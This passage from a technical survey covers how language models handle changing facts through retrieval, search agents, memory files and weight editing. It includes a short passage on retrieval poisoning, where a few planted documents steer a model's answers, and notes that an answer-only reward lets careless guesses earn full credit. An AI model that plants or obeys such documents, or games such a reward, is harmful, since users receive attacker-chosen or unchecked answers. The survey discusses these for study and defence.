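Later systems reduced this problem but did not eliminate it. In 2025, some of the ClashEval researchers reported that even with web search, about 30% of the statements in GPT-4o's answers to medical questions were not supported by the sources it cited. A claim can also be out of date even when the cited source supports it. For example, "Joan Pike runs Orrin Pumps" would pass such a check if it linked to the 2023 profile.

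### Planted documents

Anyone who can add text to a collection, for instance by editing a wiki or publishing a web page, can plant a false document in it. The attack works only if the search returns the document and the model relies on it. *PoisonedRAG* (2024) reported that a handful of planted texts in a collection of millions usually changed the answer to a question chosen by the attacker. The experiments with altered documents help explain this result, since they showed that models readily rely on plausible text.

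Researchers judge a defence by the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions to which the system gives the attacker's answer. They also measure accuracy without an attack, because a system that ignored all documents would resist every attack but gain nothing from retrieval. Some defences come with a proof that accuracy stays above a certain level as long as no more than a given number of retrieved passages are false.

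Xiang and colleagues proposed a defence of this kind in 2024, in which the model answers from each passage in isolation and the system combines the answers. If three of ten passages were planted, a simple majority vote would still select the answer supported by the other seven. But a majority vote also favours older information over recent news. If one press release names Martin Doyle and nine older articles name Joan Pike, the system will treat the press release like a planted document and answer "Joan Pike".

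## Searching the live web and keeping notes

A search agent is a language model that decides whether to search, writes the queries, reads the results, revises the queries and decides when to stop. If nine of the first ten documents are out of date, it can search again, whereas a system that searches only once has to answer from those ten. Some agents also write notes and read them later, so they can keep what they find even though their weights stay fixed.

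### The search loop

Someone asks in June 2026 who runs Orrin Pumps, and the agent's training corpus ends in December 2025. The agent first has to decide whether to search. Searching takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only if

$$(s - p)\,v > c$$

where *p* is the probability that the answer from the weights is right, *s* is the probability of a right answer after searching, *v* is the value of a right answer and *c* is the cost of the search. Suppose *s* is 0.95 and a search costs a fifth as much as a right answer is worth. The weights give "Joan Pike" a probability of 0.80, so searching would add only 0.15 and the agent should skip it. But the 0.80 dates from December. If one in ten chief executives leaves in any six months, Pike's probability has fallen to 0.72 by June. Searching now adds 0.23, which is enough to justify it.

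The agent searches for "Orrin Pumps chief executive". The top results are the 2023 magazine profile and an undated business directory, and both name Pike. One-shot retrieval would end here, with the wrong answer. The agent can consider the profile's age and search for "Orrin Pumps new chief executive 2026", which brings up a trade magazine's report that Martin Doyle took over in March. It then opens the leadership page on Orrin's website, which lists Doyle, and stops.

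Developers train agents to do this largely through reinforcement learning. *Search-R1* (Jin et al., 2025) describes a simple version for open-weight models. The model tries each question several times, mixing reasoning with searches, and earns a reward if its final answer matches the known one. Suppose it tries the Orrin question eight times. In four attempts, it answers after one search and gets one right. In the other four, it searches again before answering and gets three right. Training makes the four successful attempts, including their search queries, more likely and the four failures less likely. Because most of the successes include a second search, the model learns to search again more often. Training leaves out the text of the retrieved pages because the model didn't write it.

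If the reward depends only on the final answer, an agent that guesses correctly after a careless search gets the same reward as one that checked. This kind of reward also requires training questions with settled answers, so the model gets little practice with facts that have just changed.

### What search adds

Google's FACTS benchmark tests models with and without search. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) gave every model the same search engine, so differences in the scores reflect how well each model used it. These results date from December 2025.

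| Model | Correct, closed-book part (%) | Correct, search part (%) | Declined, search part (%) | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4 | 83.8 | 4.4 | 3.4 |
| GPT-5 | 55.8 | 77.7 | 9.1 | 4.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.6 | 73.2 | 16.9 | 4.0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0 | 67.9 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.2 | 63.9 | 12.6 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.7 | 60.0 | 21.5 | 3.4 |

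The two parts use different questions, so the difference between the columns doesn't measure the gain from searching. The closed-book part has 2,104 questions that five open-weight models all failed to answer, though the answers are in Wikipedia. Many of the 1,884 search questions take several steps. One asks how many solo studio albums an unnamed singer had released before having the most-followed Instagram account of 2017.

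Gemini 2.5 Flash allows a fairer comparison. Cheng and colleagues removed every search question that this model could answer without searching, so its score without search would be close to zero. With search it got 60% right, a large gain that applies only to questions it couldn't already answer. On one group of questions that had not yet been filtered this way, earlier Gemini models scored 30% without search and 38% with it.

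Search also seems to narrow the gap between models. Across the 15 models on the leaderboard, scores ranged from 16% to 76% closed-book and from 60% to 84% with search. GPT-5 mini, which recalled little, did better with search than Gemini 2.5 Pro, which recalled four times as much. This gives some support to using a small model that looks things up. But the benchmark hardly tests whether a model searches only when necessary, because nearly all of its questions call for a search. It also does little to test for stale answers, since three reviewers had to agree that each answer was unlikely to change within five years.

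#### Longer answers

Searching helps less when a model has to support everything it writes. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad et al., 2026) tests models with 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. A second model asked two follow-up questions in each conversation, and the instructions required the tested model to cite sources for factual claims. An automated judge opened the cited sources, including PDFs, and checked whether they supported the claims. For programming questions, it looked for invented packages and functions instead.

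Web search cut the average hallucination rate of Claude Opus 4.5 from 60.0% to 30.2%, and that of GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched on from 53.8% to 38.2%. But the rate rose slightly with search for GPT-5.2 on legal questions (from 33.5% to 35.6%) and for Opus on programming (from 25.7% to 29.0%).

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues separated reference failures, where the cited work doesn't exist or its details are wrong, from content failures, where the source doesn't support the claim.

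| Model | Reference failures (%) | Content failures (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4 | 51.6 |

With search, the models seldom invented a paper, but they often misreported what a real one contained. One reason is that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results. A user who only checks that a cited paper exists will miss most of these errors. The judge agreed with human reviewers on only 87.9% of decisions about content, so small differences between models mean little.

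#### Hard-to-find facts

BrowseComp, which OpenAI released in April 2025, has 1,266 questions with short answers that are hard to find but easy to check. Question writers start with an obscure fact and describe it through several clues, none of which leads straight to it. At launch, GPT-4o with browsing scored 1.9%, while OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent trained for long searches, scored 51.5%. In September 2026 OpenAI reported 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra, 90.8% for Claude Opus 5, 90.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.4% for Claude Fable 5.

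Agents have therefore become very good at persistent searching in about 17 months. BrowseComp suits them because an agent can test each candidate answer against all the clues and keep searching until one fits. Agents might also find copies of BrowseComp's answers online, which would inflate their scores. An agent can't check its answer to the question about Orrin's chief executive in the same way, because "Joan Pike" fits the question and there are web pages that support it.

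### News and elections

Tests with everyday questions give worse results. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade about 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The journalists found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sourcing problems were the most common, with serious ones in 31% of answers, and 20% had major accuracy errors, including outdated information. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

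Some of the errors were like the one about Joan Pike. Several assistants named Francis as the current pope weeks after his death and the election of Leo XIV. Few events get more coverage, so the right answer was available on the web.

The BBC had run a smaller round on its own a few months earlier. Between the two rounds, the share of answers with significant problems in the BBC's part of the test fell from 51% to 37%. Both rounds predate the current models, so these rates are poor estimates for late 2026.

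More recent evidence comes from the US midterm elections. The consulting firm Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search products for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good, as McQue (2026) reported for the broadcaster NPR in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR story, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the errors could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline.

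The error rate depended more on the chatbot than on the question. About a third of Claude's answers were wrong or outdated, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. If all seven products answered the same number of questions, the other four were wrong about 7% of the time on average. Claude's errors included registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones.

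Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. That interface gives programmers the model without the instructions built into the Claude app, and they have to switch on web search themselves. According to McQue, the nonprofit replied that it got comparable results through the web interface. If so, the choice of interface explains little of Claude's error rate, though separate figures for each would make this easier to judge. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's election answers.

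An accurate answer can also leave out what a voter needs. In tests by the States United Democracy Center, described in *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings*, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to authoritative election information less than half the time and often gave incomplete or inconsistent answers. State election offices post election deadlines on their official websites, so an agent that checked those sites first would avoid many of the errors.

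### How live search fails

The first failure occurs before any search. An agent that doesn't allow for the age of its knowledge has no reason to look for a newer answer when it is confident in an outdated one. Some questions contain a cue, such as "now" or "latest", but Pęzik and colleagues' question about lead in workers' blood did not. A developer can tell an agent always to search for officeholders, prices, laws and deadlines, which catches many such cases but makes simple questions slower and more expensive to answer.

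Agreement between websites can also be misleading. Suppose an agent has to choose between two names that seem equally likely at first, and a typical website gives the right one 80% of the time. If one site gives a name, the odds are four to one that it is right. If three sites give the same name and each checked it independently, the odds rise to 4³, or 64, to one. But if two of them copied the third, the odds are still only four to one. The copies may look quite different, because people and programs reword what they copy, so an agent has to trace a claim to its origin to know how strong the evidence is.

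AI-written pages make this harder because they cost almost nothing to produce. A page that an outdated model writes can mislead a search agent the same day, long before it reaches a training corpus. Someone may also publish misleading pages deliberately. In March 2025 the rating company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on false claims spread by Pravda, a network of pro-Russian websites that published 3.6 million articles in 2024. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time.

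Many reliable sites block AI crawlers or charge for access. An agent that can't open a newspaper's report may rely on a site that copied it, or on a search engine's two-line excerpt. For *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025), Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly and sometimes cited copies of an article instead of the original. The BBC lifted its block on the assistants' crawlers for its first round of tests, so ordinary users may have received worse answers about the news than the graders did.

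### Notes and memory files

A search result normally disappears from the model's context when the conversation ends. To keep it, an agent can write a note in a file or database outside the model and read it later. Notes may record facts, a user's preferences or how to do a task, such as which command runs a company's tests.

Developers use several designs for agent memory. The simplest keeps the whole history in the context window until it no longer fits. Another uses a notepad, a short text that the model rewrites as it works and that the program puts back into the context at each step. Mem0 extracts separate memories from the agent's work and fetches the most relevant ones when needed, much as RAG fetches passages. ACE keeps a "playbook" of lessons in the model's prompt and updates it after each task, without training the model.

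When the context fills up, many agents use compaction, which replaces the history with a summary. Each summary can lose details, and later summaries cannot restore them. If every compaction keeps 90% of the details, about 59% remain after five.

In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature for its coding agent Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows. If the notes omit why an earlier repair failed, the agent can look for the original test result in those windows.

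Notes can become outdated just as weights can. Suppose an agent looked up Orrin Pumps in February 2026 and wrote "Chief executive: Joan Pike". In June it finds the note and doesn't search. The note was accurate when written and is more recent than the training corpus, so the agent has some reason to trust it. A date and a source would help it decide whether to check again.

An agent may also save its own mistakes. In HalluHard, 3% to 20% of the incorrect references in a model's first reply reappeared later in the conversation. A memory file can carry such errors into other conversations. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) warns that an agent can store its own reflections and later retrieve them as if they were facts. It recommends relying more on real-world outcomes and user corrections.

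### Do agents learn from experience?

Many memory tests ask a model questions about a stored history, which measures whether it can find old information but not whether experience makes it better at new tasks. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests for that improvement by giving agents a series of related problems whose common structure they have to discover.

In one task, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table and column names are obscure, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may make up to 15 exploratory queries per question and is rewarded more for using fewer. An agent that remembers the layout should soon need only a few queries. Halfway through, the database changes, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong. The other five tasks involve software,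 radio signals, disease outbreaks, sales forecasts and poker.

A strong model might do well on every problem without learning anything. Asawa and colleagues therefore run each system twice, once with its accumulated experience and once with a fresh start for each problem, and calculate

$$\text{normalised gain} = \frac{\text{score with experience} - \text{score without}}{\text{maximum score} - \text{score without}}$$

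If an agent saves 20% of its query budget without experience and 40% with it, out of a maximum of 100%, its gain is 0.20/0.80, or 25%. A second measure, normalised reward, uses GPT-5.4's score without experience as the baseline instead of the system's own, to show how well the system performs overall.

| System | Model | Gain (%) | Reward (%) | Cost per run ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4 | 22.3 | 30.4 |
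| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9 | 19.0 | 38.6 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2 | 3.5 | 31.5 |
| Mem0 | GPT-5.4 | 20.2 | 15.1 | 18.3 |
| Full history | GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 18.4 |
| ACE playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6 | 4.6 | 62.8 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8 | 8.0 | 14.3 |

Even the best system achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the full history beats dedicated memory systems. Their results support this strongly for the playbook, which cost over three times as much as the full history and gained less than half as much, but only weakly for Mem0, which had the same gain and cost as the full history and a reward within the margin of error. The task sequences are also fairly short, with tens of problems each. An agent that works for months can't keep everything in its context, so it has to select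 or compress what it keeps.

With Sonnet, agents using the notepad were best at applying lessons to a changed environment but slower to absorb new information. Keeping the full history helped agents adapt within one environment, but with GPT-5.4 almost all of that benefit disappeared when the environment changed. Agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs despite feedback that their answers were wrong.

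*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) also measures whether agents improve over a series of tasks, and whether irrelevant experience gets in the way. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), it uses controlled sequences of tasks in coding, in-depth research and language reasoning to test memory and the ability to combine what an agent learned in different tasks. Controlling the sequence matters because an agent can only benefit from experience if an earlier task contains something useful for a later one.

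Memories of past tasks can interfere with new ones. *AdMem* (2026) tested agents on text games, web research and other tasks, and found that adding a memory of past procedures often made them perform worse. A procedure that works for one task may not suit the next, so the agent has to judge whether it applies.

*Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) isolated this effect by varying when the agent retrieved a stored rule, without changing the rule itself. A rule for fixing one kind of error could improve overall results when the agent retrieved it only for matching tasks, but it made results worse when the agent retrieved it for every task.

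## Editing single facts in the weights

Knowledge editing corrects a chosen fact by changing a few of a model's weights, which search results and notes leave unchanged. The model can then give the new answer without a search or extra text in its context. This often works for a single fact, but much less well for other facts that depend on it. Long series of edits usually damage the model.

### A lookup from subject to attribute

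Each layer of a transformer has two parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Both add their output to the token's hidden state, a running list of numbers. The feed-forward network ends by multiplying its numbers by a matrix *W*, and editing methods treat this step as a lookup:

$$W k = v$$

The input numbers form the key *k*, which identifies a subject, and the output numbers form the value *v*, which holds what the model has learned about that subject.

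Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for this lookup with an experiment called causal tracing. (This is Kevin Meng, not the Meng of Know2Guess.) They ran GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, three times on each of 1,000 facts. In the first run the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown", predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every hidden state. In the second they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually spoils the answer. In the third they keep the noise but restore one hidden state, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. They repeat this for every token and layer and measure how much each restored state helps:

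$$\text{indirect effect} = P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise, one state restored}) - P(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, feed-forward output accounted for up to 6.6 points and attention for only 1.6, while attention mattered more at the end of the sentence. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve a subject's attributes as the model processes the last token of the subject's name, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the position where the answer begins.

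Even the best single state recovered less than half of the loss, so a fact may well be spread across several layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) reported surprising differences between where causal tracing locates facts and where edits work. A successful edit to one layer is therefore weak evidence that the model stored the fact there.

### How the edits work

The first two methods here, ROME and MEMIT, date from 2022. As tools they are history, but later methods keep most of their mathematics.

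ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues built to test their account, changes one matrix, *W*, in one layer. To make a model name Martin Doyle as head of Orrin Pumps, a program first finds the key, *k*\*. It feeds the model "Orrin Pumps" after each of 50 short random openings and averages the numbers that enter *W* at the last token of the name.

Next it searches for the value, a vector *v*\* that makes the model answer "Martin Doyle" when *v*\* replaces the output of *W* at that token. The weights stay fixed during this search. The search also penalises any change in how the model continues "Orrin Pumps is a", so that the model still treats Orrin as a pump company.

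Finally it changes the matrix:

$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1} k_*)^T}{(C^{-1} k_*)^T k_*}$$

*C* records how the numbers in keys vary together in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by *k*\* cancels the fraction's denominator and leaves exactly *v*\*. For any other key *k*, the output moves in the same direction by a share of the full change:

$$\text{share} = \frac{k_*^T C^{-1} k}{k_*^T C^{-1} k_*}$$

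Suppose keys had two numbers and *C* were the identity matrix, which has no effect. If Orrin's key is (1, 0), a rival company with the key (0.6, 0.8) gets 60% of the push towards "Martin Doyle", and one with the key (0, 1) gets none. The real *C* minimizes the average disturbance to common keys. The added matrix is "rank-one", meaning that it is a single column multiplied by a single row. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) used this unusual structure to identify the edited layer.

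MEMIT, from Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, stores many facts at once. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains, ROME requires the matrix to return the new value exactly, whereas MEMIT only minimises the squared error, which makes a single formula for a whole batch possible:

$$\Delta = R K_1^T \,(C_0 + K_1 K_1^T)^{-1}$$

The columns of *K*₁ are the new keys, *R* holds the gaps between the desired values and the current ones, and *C*₀ represents the keys of existing knowledge. Increasing *C*₀ protects old facts more but stores new ones less exactly. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers, six in the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. The first of the six supplies a sixth of the change, the next a fifth of what remains, and so on, so each contributes about equally. After 10,000 edits with MEMIT, GPT-J answered 96.7%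 of the edited prompts correctly, compared with 21.0% when ROME was applied to one fact after another.

MEMIT discourages changes to old facts, and Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to rule them out. They collected the keys of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia in a matrix *K*₀ and calculated a projection *P* that removes from an edit every direction those keys use. What remains is called the null space. The edit then has no effect on the protected facts:

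$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = W K_0 \quad \text{because} \quad P K_0 = 0$$

If the protected keys all lay along (1, 0), an edit to a subject with the key (0.6, 0.8) could use only the second number. It could still store the new fact but would need a larger change. In practice hardly any direction is completely unused, so AlphaEdit also treats directions that the sampled keys barely use as unused. Its protection is therefore approximate and covers the sampled facts but not necessarily others.

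### What counts as a successful edit

The edits in CounterFact, the usual test set, replace true facts with false ones, so a model is unlikely to prefer the new answer before the edit. For example, an edit might change the Space Needle's location from Seattle to Paris. The efficacy score is the share of edits after which the new answer, "Paris", is more probable than "Seattle" in the edited sentence. The paraphrase score applies the same test to other wordings of the sentence. The neighbourhood score, also called specificity, measures side effects using prompts about other Seattle landmarks, for which "Seattle" should still be more probable.

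On GPT-2 XL, ROME scored 100% for efficacy and 96.4% for paraphrases. Its neighbourhood score was 75.4%, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model and 40.4% for ordinary fine-tuning, which also reached 100% efficacy. When Pierre Curie's field was edited to medicine, some of the other methods also changed the physicist Robert Millikan's field to medicine.

Scores like these overstate how often edits work in normal use. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, edited one fact at a time into models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and then asked the models questions in the normal way. The average success rate across six methods on Llama 2 was 38.5%, compared with about 96% in the usual tests.

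Much of the gap comes from two testing habits. Many tests feed the model the correct tokens as it answers. If the correct answer is "Martin Doyle", a model that would have started with "Joan" loses credit for that token, but it is then given "Martin" and gets credit for adding "Doyle". Tests also cut the answer off at the length of the correct one. Asked when April Fools' Day ends at noon, one edited model wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd", but the usual test would have scored only "April 1st". When Yang and colleagues let Llama 3 finish its answers, ROME's success rate fell from 78% to 56%.

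The 38.5% average is also a little low because two of the six methods did very badly. ROME succeeded 58.5% of the time, MEMIT 55.2% and a form of fine-tuning 61.1%. These three methods correct a single fact more than half the time, but an engineer has to check each result.

### Ripple effects

When Martin Doyle replaces Joan Pike, other answers have to change too. Cohen and colleagues found that editing methods often miss these ripple effects, and they divided the possible failures into six kinds. The questions here apply those six kinds to Orrin.

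| Test | Question after the edit | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Which company does Martin Doyle run? | Yes |
| Fact about the new answer | Where did Orrin's chief executive go to university? | Yes |
| Route through another subject | Who runs the company that makes the P40 pump? | Yes |
| Other name for the subject | Who runs Orrin Pumps Ltd? | Yes |
| Other correct answers | Who else is on the board, after an edit adds a director? | No |
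| Other facts about the subject | Where is Orrin's head office? | No |

Cohen and colleagues found that larger models handled ripple effects better, and that edits to frequently mentioned subjects caused more logical errors. This is a problem for editing because the best-known subjects also have the most facts that depend on them.

Part of the failure arises because ROME ties the new value to the key for "Orrin Pumps". A question that begins with "Martin Doyle" produces a different key, so the edit may hardly affect the answer. Meng and colleagues acknowledged that each edit works in only one direction, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

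Later researchers have tried two kinds of remedy. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) leaves the weights unchanged and puts the new fact in the context with step-by-step reasoning. It notes that edited models do worst on the two-step questions in Cohen and colleagues' test, and that performance generally falls with more steps. *ChainEdit* (2025) uses logical rules to carry an edit over to connected facts. One such rule might be that a company's chief executive works for that company. Rules can cover consequences that someone has thought of, but each extra fact to change lengthens the series of edits.

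Changing one fact can also change others that should stay the same. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, taught four recent open-weight models false facts, such as that the capital of France is Lyon. They then asked about facts up to five links away in a graph of 432,562 facts from Wikipedia. The models got about 36% of the connected facts they had previously answered correctly wrong after the change. Errors were most common when the answer was a widely mentioned person, place or thing. Similar names explained few of the errors, as pairs with very similar names made up less than 1% of the total.

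These updates used fine-tuning on hundreds of questions and answers, so the 36% figure is not an estimate for ROME or MEMIT. It does show how far the damage from changing one fact can spread. Making the model keep its original answers on a small set of popular facts during the update reduced the damage.

### Thousands of edits

Every edit slightly disturbs the values of other keys, and these disturbances add up. Suppose each edit shifts an unrelated value by 1% of its size. After 1,000 edits, the value has moved by about 32% (√1,000 × 1%) if the shifts point in random directions, or by ten times its own size if they all point the same way. Each new edit also starts from a model that earlier edits have distorted, and it can undo those edits.

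*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) edited GPT-J one fact at a time, making 2,000 edits with MEMIT. The neighbourhood score fell steadily with both ROME and MEMIT, but MEMIT lost only about a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

Yang and colleagues got much worse results when they used more realistic questions to test the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after 1,000 edits made one by one.

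| Method | Edited questions answered correctly (%) | Score on unrelated questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| MEMIT | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuning (FT-M) | 22.9 | 0.4 |
| WISE | 7.2 | 10.4 |
| GRACE | 2.2 | 100.0 |

WISE and GRACE keep new facts in a separate memory and leave the original weights unchanged. GRACE fully preserved the model's other knowledge, but it hardly ever produced the new answers. Its edits generalise poorly, and many failed when ordinary instructions came before the question.

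Regularisation, which limits how an edit can change the weights, recovers more. Fang and colleagues compared several methods on the same Llama 3 model after 2,000 edits, using the usual, more generous tests. RECT and PRUNE are earlier regularised methods. The last column shows results on zsRE, a set of questions where the new answer must be the model's top prediction to count as correct.

| Method | Efficacy (%) | Paraphrase (%) | Neighbourhood (%) | Efficacy, zsRE (%) |
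|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 | 37.0 |
| ROME | 64.4 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 2.0 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 | 34.6 |
| PRUNE | 68.3 | 64.8 | 49.8 | 24.8 |
| RECT | 66.1 | 63.6 | 61.4 | 86.1 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 | 94.5 |

The first three scores only compare two answers, so a model that had lost all knowledge of the facts would score about 50%. ROME's 64.4% is close to that. AlphaEdit is clearly the best, but its neighbourhood score is almost 22 points below the unedited model's, despite the proof that it does not change preserved knowledge. The proof covers only the sampled keys, and many neighbours were presumably not among them.

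Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, confirmed these efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores and then kept editing. At 5,000 edits, efficacy had fallen to between 48% and 49% on all four models they tested, about what guessing would give. At 10,000 edits, efficacy was still at that level for two models but had risen to 69% for the larger Llama 3 model and 98% for GPT-J. They could not tell whether GPT-J had recovered or the evaluation was at fault. Efficacy may collapse because thousands of edits fill the limited room in the null space.

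General ability declined too. The larger Llama 3 model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to nearly 0.1 by 10,000 edits. It became less reliable at refusing unsafe requests after about 5,000 edits. Even at 2,000 edits, the edited models often wrote incoherent text, though a fault in the published code may partly explain this.

AlphaEdit also works less well on some models. After 2,000 edits, its efficacy was 99.8% on Qwen2.5-3B but 45% on Gemma 2 and 49% on Phi-3. Gemma 2 rescales the feed-forward output before adding it to the hidden state, which may violate AlphaEdit's assumption that a change to the matrix produces a proportional change in the hidden state.

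### WikiBigEdit

False facts about landmarks poorly represent the updates a deployed model needs. Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, built a much larger test, WikiBigEdit, from real changes to Wikidata. A program compared snapshots of the database from February to July 2024 and extracted the facts that people had added or changed. It dropped ambiguous cases, such as facts that would lead to questions with several right answers, and GPT-3.5 turned the rest into questions. The test has 506,035 questions in eight batches, which a model has to learn in order.

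The test's questions are based on changes in Wikidata, so they mix recent news with obscure old facts that someone had only just recorded, such as the doctoral advisor of Omar Khayyám, the medieval mathematician and poet. Five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters failed about 82% of the questions before any update.

After each batch, Thede and colleagues asked the updated questions, reworded versions, and versions in the voice of a character such as a pirate. They also asked questions whose answers should stay the same, and two-step questions that combine two updated facts, such as that the podcast is named after the iPod and that Apple makes the iPod.

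The study compared four editing methods with retrieval and with further training. The retrieval method stored the new questions and answers and fetched the two closest matches. The further training used LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. The study tested LoRA alone and with merging, which blends each new set of matrices with the earlier ones.

| Approach | Result |
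|---|---|
| ROME, R-ROME and MEMIT | Collapsed within a few hundred updates |
| WISE | Fell back to the unedited model's accuracy within 10,000 updates |
| LoRA | Worked well for about 100,000 updates, then fell to the unedited level or below |
| LoRA with merging | Started more slowly, but led LoRA alone after about 100,000 updates |
| Retrieval | Almost perfect on updated questions, 79% on reworded ones, 66% in a character's voice |

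Retrieval clearly performed best, but responses took up to twice as long. Its near-perfect score is inflated because the store contained the test questions word for word. The 79% score on reworded questions is a fairer measure, and accuracy on reworded versions of older questions fell as the store grew.

Retrieval barely helped with two-step questions. The search found both necessary facts only 10% of the time, probably because the questions leave out the linking item, such as the iPod. Even with both facts, the models often failed to combine them.

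Among methods that don't slow the model down, LoRA with merging beat the specialised editors. The comparison did not include AlphaEdit, but half a million updates is 50 times the largest number Suresh and Hariharan tried.

### The old fact is still there

An edited model that gives the new answer may still hold the old one. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) looked for weights that many edits have in common. They used 3,000 edits to train a single mask, which sets chosen entries of an edited matrix to zero. The mask had to restore the original answers for all of these edits while removing few weights and leaving the model's other behaviour alone. They then applied it to edits it had not been trained on and counted how often the original answer again became more probable than the new one.

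| Method | Model | Weights removed from the edited layer (%) | Unseen edits reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0 | 82 |
| ROME | Llama 3.2 | 10.0 | 79 |
| ROME | Qwen 2.5 | 15.3 | 68 |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5 | 74 |
| MEMIT | Llama 3.2 | 8.8 | 78 |
| MEMIT | Qwen 2.5 | 7.9 | 70 |

Holmov and colleagues report that a mask removing typically under 10% of the edited weights reverses over 70% of unseen edits. ROME on Qwen 2.5 is the exception to both figures. The mask was never trained on the test facts, so the original answers must have come from knowledge that the edits left in place.

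The edits seem to work by overpowering the old fact. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit produced a signal about 35 times as strong as normal at the edited layer, and attention in later layers weighted that signal far too heavily. The mask removed this effect. Keeping the mask active during new ROME edits cut their success rate from 98% to 38%, so ROME largely depends on the same weights each time.

Holmov and colleagues argue that this explains why edits fail to carry over to related facts. That is plausible, but their experiments measured reversal, not ripple effects, and did not include AlphaEdit. Suppression may not be unique to editing. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) found traces of facts that a model had learned by fine-tuning and could no longer use. ROME and MEMIT are poor ways to remove private or dangerous information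 from an open-weight model, because someone with a suitable mask could recover much of it.

### Where small edits make sense

Meng and colleagues presented ROME as a tool for studying how models store facts, not as a practical way to maintain them. Editing is still useful for this research because changing a few weights tests a theory about what those weights do. Holmov and colleagues needed editing to find the shared mechanism.

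Weight editing also has practical advantages. An edit needs no index or search and takes up no room in the context window, so editing could be a good way to correct a few important errors in a small model on an offline device. Yang and colleagues, whose results are among the most damaging to weight editing, still consider it worth pursuing, and they found only minor side effects from single edits.

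The best facts to edit are those that will not change again and that few other answers depend on, such as the year Orrin Pumps was founded. An engineer can keep the original weights and, whenever a new correction arrives, apply all the corrections so far to a fresh copy in one batch. This avoids editing a model that is already distorted, and MEMIT did best in Yang and colleagues' tests when it made all its edits together. Even then, no method they tested in batches reached 30% after 1,000 edits, so the list of corrections has to stay short. The name of Orrin's chief executive is a poor choice for editing, because other answers depend on it and the board may replace Doyle too.

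## Further training on new text

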